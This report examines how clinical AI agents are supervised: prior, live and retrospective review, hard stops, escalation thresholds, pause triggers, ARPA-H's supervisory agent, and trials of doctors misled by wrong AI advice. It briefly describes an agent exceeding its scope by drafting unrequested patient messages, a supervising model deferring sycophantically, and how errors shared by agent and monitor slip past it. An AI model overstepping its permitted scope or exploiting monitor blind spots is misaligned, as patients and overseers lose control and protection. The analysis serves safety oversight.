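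A mistaken treatment may often be worse than a late one, which would justify waiting for a doctor's approval, but this has to be shown for each use. A better response to the delay is to require approval for only some steps. Software could call the stroke team and prepare the treatment room without approval, since staff can reverse both, while a doctor decides on the drug. IMDRF also describes a "supervised" arrangement in which the output takes effect without approval, but a user can intervene or stop the device. This removes the wait, but it works only if someone can spot the problem before it causes harm.

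Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, makes a different objection in the Los Angeles Times. He argues that cost and doctor shortages leave many Americans "choosing between AI and nothing". He describes patients who run out of essential medicines, and others whose urinary infections spread to the kidneys because they aren't treated promptly. Only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended drugs, he writes, and more than half die within five years. A rule requiring a doctor for each decision could leave such patients waiting for one who never becomes available. Zikry also works for Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to deliver care, so he has an interest in the answer.

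Zikry's argument is strong for patients who would otherwise get no care, but a service open to everyone will also attract patients who have a doctor. For the woman with the cough, an automatic renewal might replace a conversation that would have led to a better drug. A fair comparison has to count both groups. His objection to approval of each case also applies much less to other kinds of oversight. He wants independent evidence of safety before deployment, security testing and a clear route to accountability when AI harms a patient.

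### An illustrative calculation

The disagreement becomes easier to follow with numbers. A simple formula gives the harmful errors that get past review:

remaining harmful errors = cases × harmful error rate × (1 − share caught)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a program handles 10,000 cases and makes a harmful error in 1% of them, and its reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The reviewers miss 40 of the 100 errors. A second program with a harmful error rate of 0.1% would make only 10 errors in the same number of cases, even with no reviewer. The first program's reviewers would have to catch more than 90% of its errors to leave fewer than 10.

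This comparison slightly understates the benefit of review because it also changes the software. If reviewers caught 60% of the better program's errors, its total would fall from 10 to 4. The formula always favours adding a reviewer because it leaves out the harm that review can do.

Suppose that waiting for review harms one patient in 1,000, which adds 10 harms. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly override 1% of the correct outputs and that a tenth of those overrides harm the patient, which adds about 10 more.

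| Harms per 10,000 cases | Program with 1% errors | Program with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total without review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 40 | 4 |
| Harm from delay | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from wrong overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Total with review | 60 | 24 |

The same reviewers help patients when they check the weaker program but hurt them when they check the better one. Under these assumptions, review does more good than harm only if the program's error rate is above about 0.33%.

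The table counts every harm equally, but harms differ in severity. For the better program, review prevents 6 errors and causes 20 harms of other kinds. It is still worthwhile if a prevented error is, on average, more than about three times as bad as a harm from delay or a wrong override. That would probably be true if the errors were fatal drug interactions and the delays meant an extra day of mild symptoms. In acute stroke, the delay itself can disable the patient, so review might not be worthwhile. AMIA's principle therefore holds in a narrower form: greater potential harm justifies more review as long as the harm from reviewing doesn't grow with it.

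Review can also be selective. If the clinic could identify a tenth of cases that contained 80% of the better program's errors, and reviewed only those, it would catch about 5 of the 10 errors and cause about 2 other harms. That would leave about 7 harms in total, fewer than with full review or no review. This depends on the clinic knowing which cases are dangerous, and an error the software doesn't detect may be among the nine-tenths of cases that go unreviewed.

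The harm from lack of access can exceed all of these figures. Suppose required review meant that the clinic could treat only 2,000 of the 10,000 patients, and one in 100 of the other 8,000 came to harm without treatment. That would be 80 harms, compared with 10 from running the better program unsupervised.

A clinic reliably knows only one of these quantities, the number of cases. Xu and colleagues found few prospective studies and pilots of AI agents, so researchers have seldom measured the agents' harmful error rate in live care. Harm from delay and from wrong overrides is even harder to measure. A hospital can log how long orders wait and how often doctors reject the software's advice, but it can't tell from those records whether patients would have done better without the delay or the override. People who insist on review and people who want to drop it are therefore both relying on guesses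 about the other quantities.

### Why advice can be as dangerous as action

Software that only advises can still be high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. Software that reads a stroke scan and reports a clot or a bleed is at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale because it orders nothing, but IMDRF uses almost exactly this software as an example of Category IV.

The table of controls in the healthcare agent survey recommends none for software that gives urgent advice. Xu and colleagues include time-critical action in R3, but they pair software that only makes suggestions with R0 to R2. The FDA is more cautious here. Zikry notes that its exemption for decision support does not cover recommendations in time-critical situations.

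Suppose the software wrongly reports a clot at three in the morning, and the doctor on duty is not a radiologist. She can reject the reading, but she has only a few minutes and no second opinion, and the patient is losing brain tissue, so she will probably give the drug. The result would then be the same as if the software had ordered the drug itself. Her approval therefore can't be the main protection against such errors. The hospital has to look for them earlier, for example by testing the software on the hospital's past scans before any doctor relies on it at night.

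## Forms of supervision and limits built into the system

Testing stroke software on old scans catches some of its errors before it is used on patients. Once it is in use, a hospital can have people check its orders, and it can build in limits that block or divert an order even if nobody notices a problem. Human checks are flexible, but they are expensive and people make mistakes. Built-in limits apply to every order but cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

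### Before, during and after the order

In prior review, a clinician sees each order before it takes effect. To review the lisinopril renewal, the doctor would need the draft, the patient's own message and last kidney test, and the software's reasons for proposing the order. The doctor can still prevent any error she recognises, but she has no way of knowing about the cough if the software never asked about symptoms.

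*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful just before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and contrasts this with a nominal final review. To keep review from becoming nominal, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests showing the reasoning along with the order, setting a long enough expected reading time, and tracking how often reviewers override the software. A low override rate can mean either good software or inattentive reviewers, so a clinic could slip a few deliberately wrong drafts into the queue and count the rejections.

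In live monitoring, a clinician watches while the software works and steps in when something looks wrong. She can follow the conversation with a single patient, but if she is monitoring fifty at once, she will mostly see alerts and totals on a dashboard. She has time to stop an error in a slow process, such as a drug infusion that runs for several hours. Live monitoring works poorly for prescription renewals because the order can reach the pharmacy seconds after the conversation ends. Holding each order for an hour would give her time to intervene.

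The monitor also has to know what the software is allowed to do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* uses the term "automation surprise" for when a clinician discovers that the software has sent a message or changed a medication list without her direction. It counts this as a safety event even if the action was correct.

In retrospective review, a clinician reads some or all of the orders after the software has sent them. He may know more than someone reviewing them beforehand would, including whether the patient came back with a complaint. He can only limit the harm to the woman with the cough, by phoning her and changing the drug, but he can protect later patients by getting the fault corrected. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts this form of review only where staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve individually, and some mechanism reliably detects abnormal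 actions before they hurt anyone. Its illustrative rules would let software submit some low-risk insurance requests without a clinician's approval, but never a clinical order. These rules are stricter than Utah's, which already let software send renewals.

### The cost in clinician time

A staffing calculation based on invented assumptions shows why services want to move from prior review to sampling. In this example, a service receives 1,000 renewal requests a day, seven days a week. A clinician needs two minutes to read one order carefully and can give 30 hours a week to the work. Live monitoring requires one clinician on duty at all hours because the service never closes.

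Prior review then takes 7,000 × 2 = 14,000 minutes a week, or about 233 hours, which is the work of 7.8 clinicians. The table shows the same calculation for the other forms of review and for a service a tenth of the size.

| Form of review | Clinicians needed at 1,000 requests a day | Clinicians needed at 100 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every order | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Live monitoring around the clock | 5.6 | 5.6 |
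| Retrospective review of every order | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Retrospective review of one order in ten | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Reading every order afterwards takes as long as reading it beforehand, though the patient no longer has to wait. Reviewers save time by reading only a sample of the orders. Live monitoring takes 168 staff hours a week however many patients there are, which is too many for a small clinic. A large service needs relatively few hours per patient, up to the point where one person can't keep up with the alerts.

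Staffing also limits the time available for each review. A service with one reviewer for 7,000 orders a week allows about 15 seconds per order, even if its policy calls for careful reading.

Sampling is much better at finding a repeated fault than at protecting any one patient. Suppose the software makes the same mistake in 1% of orders, and the reviewer recognises it whenever he sees it. A day's sample of 100 orders has about a 63% chance of containing at least one example, and he will almost certainly find one within a week. A mistake that affects one order in 10,000 would take about 14 weeks on average to appear in the sample. By then about ten patients would have received a wrong order.

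### Limits that apply to every order

The first limit is the system's permitted scope, which a clinic can set out in a document such as Liu and Liu's automation scope of practice. AMIA wants AI tools to have standards that resemble drug labels, with indications and contraindications.

Engineers have to turn a written list into access rights before it can restrain software. The usual rule is *least privilege*, which means a program gets only the access its task requires. The renewal software needs to read the medication list and kidney tests and send one kind of order, but it doesn't need to edit the patient's diagnoses. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points to SMART on FHIR, a technical standard that lets a hospital limit a program's access by type of data, patient and session. The chapter recommends that hospitals negotiate these limits when they buy a product, because many vendors ask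 for broad access to make installation easier. Tight access also guards against scope creep. For example, an agent with permission to route messages might decide that a test result needs follow-up and draft a message to the patient that no clinician requested.

A closed list narrows the choice further by letting the software select only from drugs and doses that clinicians have named, for example lisinopril at three strengths. A *hard stop* is a fixed rule that blocks an order regardless of the AI model's output, for instance because the patient is pregnant or reports a new symptom. If the clinic leaves a safe drug off the closed list, a patient has to wait for a doctor, but if it forgets to write a hard stop for some danger, the order goes through.

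Hard stops are most dependable outside the language model, since a model can misapply an instruction given as text. In the heart failure management software that Atman Health (2026) is developing, a language model interprets records and talks to patients, while a fixed-rule engine makes the clinical decisions. By the company's count, the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 9,600 drug-condition pairings. It checks for reasons to exclude a patient before proposing any drug, and records the logic behind each recommendation. The same facts therefore produce the same answer each time, and a cardiologist can inspect the rule.

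Atman's chief executive claims that "everything with a clinical consequence" happens inside this engine, but that seems too strong because the engine depends on facts from the language model. If a patient mentions a tickle in her throat and the model doesn't record it as a cough, the engine will apply a correct rule to the wrong facts. Old data causes the same problem. An agent's information about a patient is only as recent as its last update from the medical record, so one useful hard stop would block any order based on records more than, say, a day old.

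### Escalation and the uncertainty threshold

Many cases are neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden, and the software should hand some of these to a person. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a review of AI in kidney care, recommends explicit thresholds for which actions the software may carry out, which a clinician must confirm, and which the software must escalate. Spotting a missing blood test, for example, can be automatic. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests closer review when harm could be severe, irreversible or leave little time to respond, or when there is uncertainty, conflicting evidence or a risk of unfair treatment.

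The rules must also name who receives each case. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes advanced practice nurses as a first check on high-volume AI output, but reserves medication changes and orders for clinicians with the authority to make them. For example, a nurse could look into a reported cough, and an authorized clinician would then change the drug.

Uncertainty is the hardest of these triggers to set. Suppose the renewal software gives each order an uncertainty score from 0 to 100, based on missing data, conflicting records and how much its answer varies across repeated runs on the same case. Orders above a chosen score go to a clinician, who spends five minutes on each and always decides correctly. The table uses illustrative figures for 1,000 orders, 20 of which would harm the patient.

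| Escalate orders scoring above | Harmful orders escalated | Harmful orders missed | Needless escalations | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 14 | 6 | 46 | 5 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | 222 | 20 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 581 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches six more harmful orders but adds 34 needless escalations, or about six for each error caught. The next step, from 60 to 40, adds 44 needless escalations for each additional error caught, and the last step adds 359. At a threshold of 20, clinicians spend 50 hours on escalated cases, whereas reading all 1,000 drafts at two minutes each would take about 33. A clinic that wanted to be that cautious would do better to abandon the threshold and use prior review for every draft.

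The best threshold depends on how serious the errors are. For a mild cough, a threshold of 60 may be enough. If an error could injure a fetus, even two misses would be too many, and the clinic should use a hard stop. Low thresholds would also work less well in practice than the table shows, because a clinician who gets hundreds of false alarms a day will probably give each one less attention.

Some harmful orders will pass any practical escalation threshold because the software assigns them high confidence. In these cases, nothing in the record looks unusual, perhaps because the patient never mentioned a symptom. To find these errors, a clinic has to review some of the orders that the software did not escalate.

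### When nobody answers

An escalation protects the patient only if somebody responds. If the software refers the woman with the cough to a doctor at six on a Friday evening, it needs a rule for what happens if nobody has replied by Saturday. The clinic has to set a time limit, name the next person to contact, and choose a default action if that person doesn't answer either.

Sending nothing is usually the right default for a new drug, but a patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets can be harmed by going without them. A clinic might let the software send a week's supply of lisinopril to a patient with a mild cough and tell her that a doctor will call on Monday. Sending that supply would itself be a delegated action, so it has to fall within the permitted scope and pass the same hard stops. If she reports a swollen tongue, a rare and dangerous reaction to lisinopril, the software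 has to default to withholding the renewal and telling her to call an ambulance at once.

### Noticing decline and suspending the software

Software that was once safe may become less safe if the patients change, a pharmacy alters its data, or the vendor updates the model. AMIA worries most about systems that keep learning from the cases they handle, because their performance can drift and their decisions can become inconsistent between places or over time.

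A clinic can notice a decline in performance only if it keeps logs. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* says each entry should show which agent acted, when, for which patient, what data it used, and what action followed. For the renewal software, it would make sense to add the model version and any rule the order triggered. Without the version, nobody could tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

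*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, by Dinc and Ardic, describes three levels of monitoring. Checks on each encounter look for missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations. Operational monitoring tracks the number of alerts, how often clinicians override the software, and unusual patterns of action. Surveillance after deployment looks for falling performance and for differences between groups of patients. A rise in patient harm, such as kidney injuries, could take months to appear, but it is much stronger evidence of a problem than a jump in overrides, which shows up the same day and may have an innocent cause.

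The clinic needs preset conditions for reducing or suspending the software's autonomy. Otherwise, staff will be debating what to do while it keeps sending orders. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends making four decisions before deployment: what triggers an automatic pause, who may pause and restart the system, how the work gets done in the meantime, and how often staff test the pause function. It also recommends at least one rehearsal, which may reveal that the pause doesn't reach every part of the system or that the backup plan depends on someone who isn't available at night.

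Choosing the trigger involves the same trade-off as choosing an uncertainty threshold. Suppose the clinic samples 100 orders a day and suspends the software if three or more are harmful. If the usual rate of harmful orders is 0.5%, chance alone will trip the rule about once every 70 days. If the rate rises to 2%, the rule will trip on about one day in three. The clinic would then take about three days on average to react, during which the software would send around 60 harmful orders. A stricter trigger would shorten this delay but suspend the software by chance more often. For severe harms, a single confirmed case probably justifies a pause.

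Suspension should sometimes be only partial. The clinic could return to prior review, as Liu and Liu recommend when the evidence for delegation fails, or keep the software running only for the safest patients. But prior review requires more staff. In the staffing calculation, a large service that samples one order in ten employs less than one reviewer, and it would suddenly need almost eight. Unless it has arranged for them in advance, it will have to leave patients waiting or keep using software it no longer trusts.

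### Software that supervises other software

A second program can check the first, which avoids the need to hire human reviewers. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds medical research, is paying for both programs under its ADVOCATE scheme. A clinical agent would care for patients with heart failure between visits and could change their prescriptions. A supervisory agent would monitor and control the clinical agent.

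ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals issued in January, explicitly aims to move beyond having clinicians approve outputs before treatment. A supervisory agent would read what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the clinical agent proposes. It would estimate how urgent the patient's condition is, whether the proposal is accurate, how uncertain the reasoning is, and the risks of acting and of doing nothing. It would then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would trigger a hard stop and switch the clinical agent to a safe mode. It would also keep audit logs, monitor for drift and supply data to regulators.

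Some prior review would remain, because ARPA-H expects the participating health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk scenarios. But the programme leans towards automation. Apadula reports in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program* that an amendment made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in choosing the teams for both agents. That gives developers a reason to keep escalations low, which does not always keep patients safe.

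ARPA-H announced the winning teams in September 2026 and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building a clinical agent. In UpDoc's design, as in Atman's, a rule system built by clinicians checks every proposed action before the software carries it out. Only Stanford University is building the supervisory agent. The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, considers it the harder of the two kinds of agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Stanford plans three stages that use increasing computing power: a filter for outliers, a screen based on rules, and an auditing agent that researches a case in depth. An error that looked ordinary and broke no rule might never reach the third stage, depending on how Stanford decides which cases move on.

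The agents are still in development. Atman Health said in November 2026 that it aimed to submit its system to the FDA within the programme's first 24 months. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. Under the January schedule, the laboratory's first tests would start nine months into the programme and use simulated patients. Kaiser Permanente also plans deployments in *shadow mode*, which normally means the software runs on real cases without affecting care.

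The January call for proposals requires the clinical agent's serious error rate to be below 3% by the end of the second year. The supervisory agent must score above 95% at judging the clinical agent's accuracy and respond within a second. A single percentage can mislead, because if 3% of actions were wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and catch no errors. The evaluators will need to report separately how many errors the supervisor catches and how many correct actions it stops.

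If a check on the AI's actions stopped 95% of serious errors and let through 95% of correct actions, then out of 1,000 actions with 30 serious errors, it would stop 28 or 29 of the errors and hold up nearly 50 correct actions. Clinicians would review fewer than 80 actions instead of 1,000, and one or two serious errors would get through.

### Errors that both programs share

That calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose 10 of the 30 errors come from a cause that affects both programs, such as a medical record that omits a drug the patient takes. The supervisor would miss all 10, plus about one of the other 20. About 11 errors would reach patients, roughly seven times as many as before.

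The two agents could share causes of error. ARPA-H excludes proposals to build a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath such systems) from scratch, so both agents will start from existing models. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that UpDoc is working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. If Stanford used a model from the same family as UpDoc's, the two agents might misread the same sentence in the same way. Both agents will also learn from records at the same health systems.

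A supervising model may also agree too readily. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a tendency among models to adopt the view of the latest authoritative input rather than reason independently, which is especially dangerous when the model's job is to check that input. ARPA-H requires the two agents to be technically independent and calls for separate development and training to reduce what it terms "AI sycophancy". Separate training should help, but it cannot supply a fact missing from the patient's record.

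AMIA wants AI tools to provide explanations and documentation for review by humans, "not exclusively a secondary AI". This doesn't rule out a supervisory agent, and Stanford's system is supposed to support each claim with a reason that a person can inspect. Whether ADVOCATE meets AMIA's demand will depend on which cases people see. If clinicians see only the cases that the supervisory agent escalates, they will never see an error that both it and the AI it supervises missed, so they would also have to review a sample of the approved actions.

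Human reviewers share some of these blind spots. A doctor who reads the same incomplete record can make the same mistake as the software. But unlike the supervisory agent as ARPA-H describes it, the doctor can phone the patient and ask what else the patient takes. The best second check probably uses different information, whether a person or a program performs it. For the renewal, the check might compare the clinic's medication list with the pharmacy's record of what it dispensed.

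### Supervision beyond the single case

Reviewing orders one at a time won't settle whether the clinic should have bought the software or whether last month's update made it worse. AMIA's four loops assign such questions to people at different points in the software's life. For the renewal software, they would work like this:

- In the *design loop*, clinicians and patients might discover that people answer "no" when asked about side effects but "yes" when asked about a cough.
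- The *clinical loop* covers who starts a request and how the screen presents the output, as well as whether the clinician accepts it.
- The *governance loop* includes decisions about trade-offs, so the choice between a threshold of 60 and one of 40 belongs here. It weighs patients' safety against clinicians' time.
- In the *learning loop*, somebody has to audit accuracy and fairness after deployment and take responsibility when the model changes.

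Prior review and live monitoring belong to the clinical loop, whereas retrospective review mostly serves the learning loop. The loops depend on one another. If a reviewer finds that the software has renewed lisinopril for several patients with a cough, phoning those patients solves only part of the problem. The designers also have to change the question the software asks, the governance committee has to approve the new version, and whoever runs the learning loop has to check that the errors stop. If a hospital relies on the clinical loop alone, the same mistake will keep recurring, and staff may not always catch it.

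AMIA sets no minimum sample, response time or error rate for any of the loops. If an update in January caused the software to miss coughs, a committee that meets twice a year might not discuss it until June. By then, a service handling 1,000 requests a day would have processed about 150,000 renewals.

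## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human review depends on someone noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers can measure how often doctors notice by giving them AI advice with known errors and seeing how their decisions change.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Graders who didn't know each physician's group then scored the reasoning.

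The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

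Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but their design can't separate that bias from the effect of lacking correct advice. The comparison group received correct advice, which presumably helped, so a physician who recognised and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have missed out on that help. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether wrong advice is worse than none. The trial was also small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the analysis includes 44.

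Radiologists were much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong in an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

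Doctors may defer to people much as they defer to AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

### Doctors who answer before they see the AI

Researchers can't tell whether wrong advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice unless they know what the doctors would have decided alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After answering each question, they read CORA's answer, judged whether its sources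 supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the program helped them overall. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% | 71% |
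| Physician right afterwards | 90% | 34% | 83% |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians reached the right answer only about a third of the time, and they would have done better without seeing its answer. The earlier calculation of remaining errors assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors, which looks high by comparison. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, and the physicians' final answers on these questions were less accurate.

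That doesn't show that a clinic should remove the doctor, because an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, while a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask about a cough that nobody wrote down.

When CORA disagreed with a physician who had started with the right answer, the physician was much more likely to abandon that answer if a cited source seemed to support CORA. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the change of mind, because a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the source more generously.

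Other ways of showing the software's reasons have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that used tools and showed its steps with one that didn't use tools. Over-reliance on wrong output was slightly lower with the first model (23.9%) than with the second (27.4%).

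### Experiments in which doctors resisted

Pathologists have been harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without AI. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 (10%) the pathologist adopted its error and made the diagnosis worse. The share would be higher among cases that the pathologist had read correctly alone, which is the fairer comparison with the dermatology study.

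In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. However, the pathologists' answers did move closer to the AI's wrong output under time pressure.

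It isn't clear why the results differ so much between studies. Task difficulty is one plausible reason, since a doctor who is sure of her own reading has less cause to defer to the AI. Physicians in the dermatology study got 29% of the questions wrong on their own. The frequency of AI errors could matter too. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, which gave an attentive doctor good reason to be suspicious. A doctor who sees one error in 200 renewals gets far less warning, so she might miss a larger share of the errors.

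### A physician who reviews the case later

Google has studied a fuller version of prior review, in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician approves the advice afterwards. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE, the company's experimental diagnostic chatbot. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, works in three steps:

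1. The chatbot asks about symptoms and medical history. A separate program checks each message before the patient sees it and tries to remove any diagnosis or recommendation for that patient.
2. The system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note and the transcript, edits the text, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

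Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had 20 members each and followed the same rule against giving advice. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians graded the results.

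AMIE did well as an interviewer. According to an automated grader, AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of scenarios, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). Physicians spent roughly 40% less time on a review than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation.

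The physicians' reviews added much less. The physicians approved 93.3% of AMIE's messages, with or without edits, but the independent graders judged that in 43.3% of scenarios the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, perhaps because those diagnoses had more room for improvement.

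There are reasons not to blame the reviewers too much. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented. The graders may also have disagreed with the reviewers on matters of judgment, such as how soon a patient should be seen. In interviews, reviewers complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly, so they lacked one of the main advantages a doctor has over a second program.

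The simulation limits what the study can show about patients. The scenarios had known answers, the conversations were text only, and actors with a script are probably more consistent than sick people. None of the clinicians had trained for this unfamiliar way of working, which may have worsened the performance of both the human interviewers and the reviewers. All of the researchers worked for Google's parent company.

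### Real patients and a live supervisor

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tried a different version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Patients typed to it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell them about possible diagnoses, which it framed as matters to discuss with their clinician.

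A physician watched every patient's conversation with AMIE live through screen sharing. The physician had instructions to stop the chat if anyone was in immediate danger, the chat seriously distressed the patient, something in it could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the seven supervising physicians stopped a conversation. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future.

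Although there were no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a service that handled 1,000 conversations a day would need about 30 interventions a day. The patients were relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. The study had no comparison group.

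The study provides very little evidence of how well supervisors catch errors, because nobody planted any and the conversations seem to have contained few serious ones. The supervisors worked in ideal conditions, with one conversation to watch and nothing else to do. The treating clinicians worked in more ordinary conditions. They were supposed to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to.

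### Whether supervisors keep their skills

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually get worse at the task she is supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial in 12 English hospitals in which the software raised this rate from 48.4% to 56.6%.

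In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to show them where to look. If so, a hospital that suspends faulty software and goes back to human judgment may find that judgment worse than before. The same doctors might also be less likely to notice a growth that the software missed.

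The study was observational and compared two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The centres did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so there was no control group to show what would have happened anyway. The researchers also did not test whether the doctors had become worse at catching the software's errors, which is a somewhat different skill from finding growths unaided. The result is a good reason to monitor supervisors' performance, but it is too weak to show how much skill doctors lose by using AI routinely.

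*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that institutions should maintain pathologists' ability to read tissue even if AI can handle the volume, because oversight depends on that ability. A hospital could have doctors handle some cases without AI, which would give them practice and show whether their accuracy was slipping. New doctors are a harder problem because they may never acquire the skill.

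### Why agreement proves little

A low rate of disagreement between doctors and software is evidence of safety only if the two reached their answers independently. Agreement rates feature in the debate over Utah's prescribing pilots.

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the questions, and on those they will be right almost 99% of the time. If the doctor instead accepts whatever the program says, they will agree on every question but be right only 90% of the time, so the doctor's agreement no longer provides a check on the program.

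Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the AI without copying it, because both work from the same image or record. Baydili and colleagues describe a study of software that classifies bowel growths. Experienced doctors were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When they agreed, they were right only 78.1% of the time. For a two-way classification, that figure should have been about 88% if their mistakes were unrelated.

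To find out whether the reviewer or the AI is right, a hospital needs independent evidence, such as a laboratory result, the patient's later course, or the opinion of an expert who hasn't seen the AI's answer. Even this evidence can be imperfect, because a patient may recover from a mild infection despite being given the wrong drug.

Shiyi Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, imagines a clinic whose chatbot rates patients' suicide risk. Clinicians have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" ratings over the past year, and then a patient rated low-risk dies by suicide. Xu proposes that such a pattern should trigger a review of whether the software is in practice working alone. The pattern is a sensible reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the clinicians had stopped checking.

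### What meaningful oversight requires

Critics of the clinician in the loop raise different objections. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to treating busy clinicians as the final guarantee of safety. Price argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI, and that more teaching would only partly help because automation bias would remain. AMIA says "clinician checks output" is not enough because a clinician has limited information in any one encounter.

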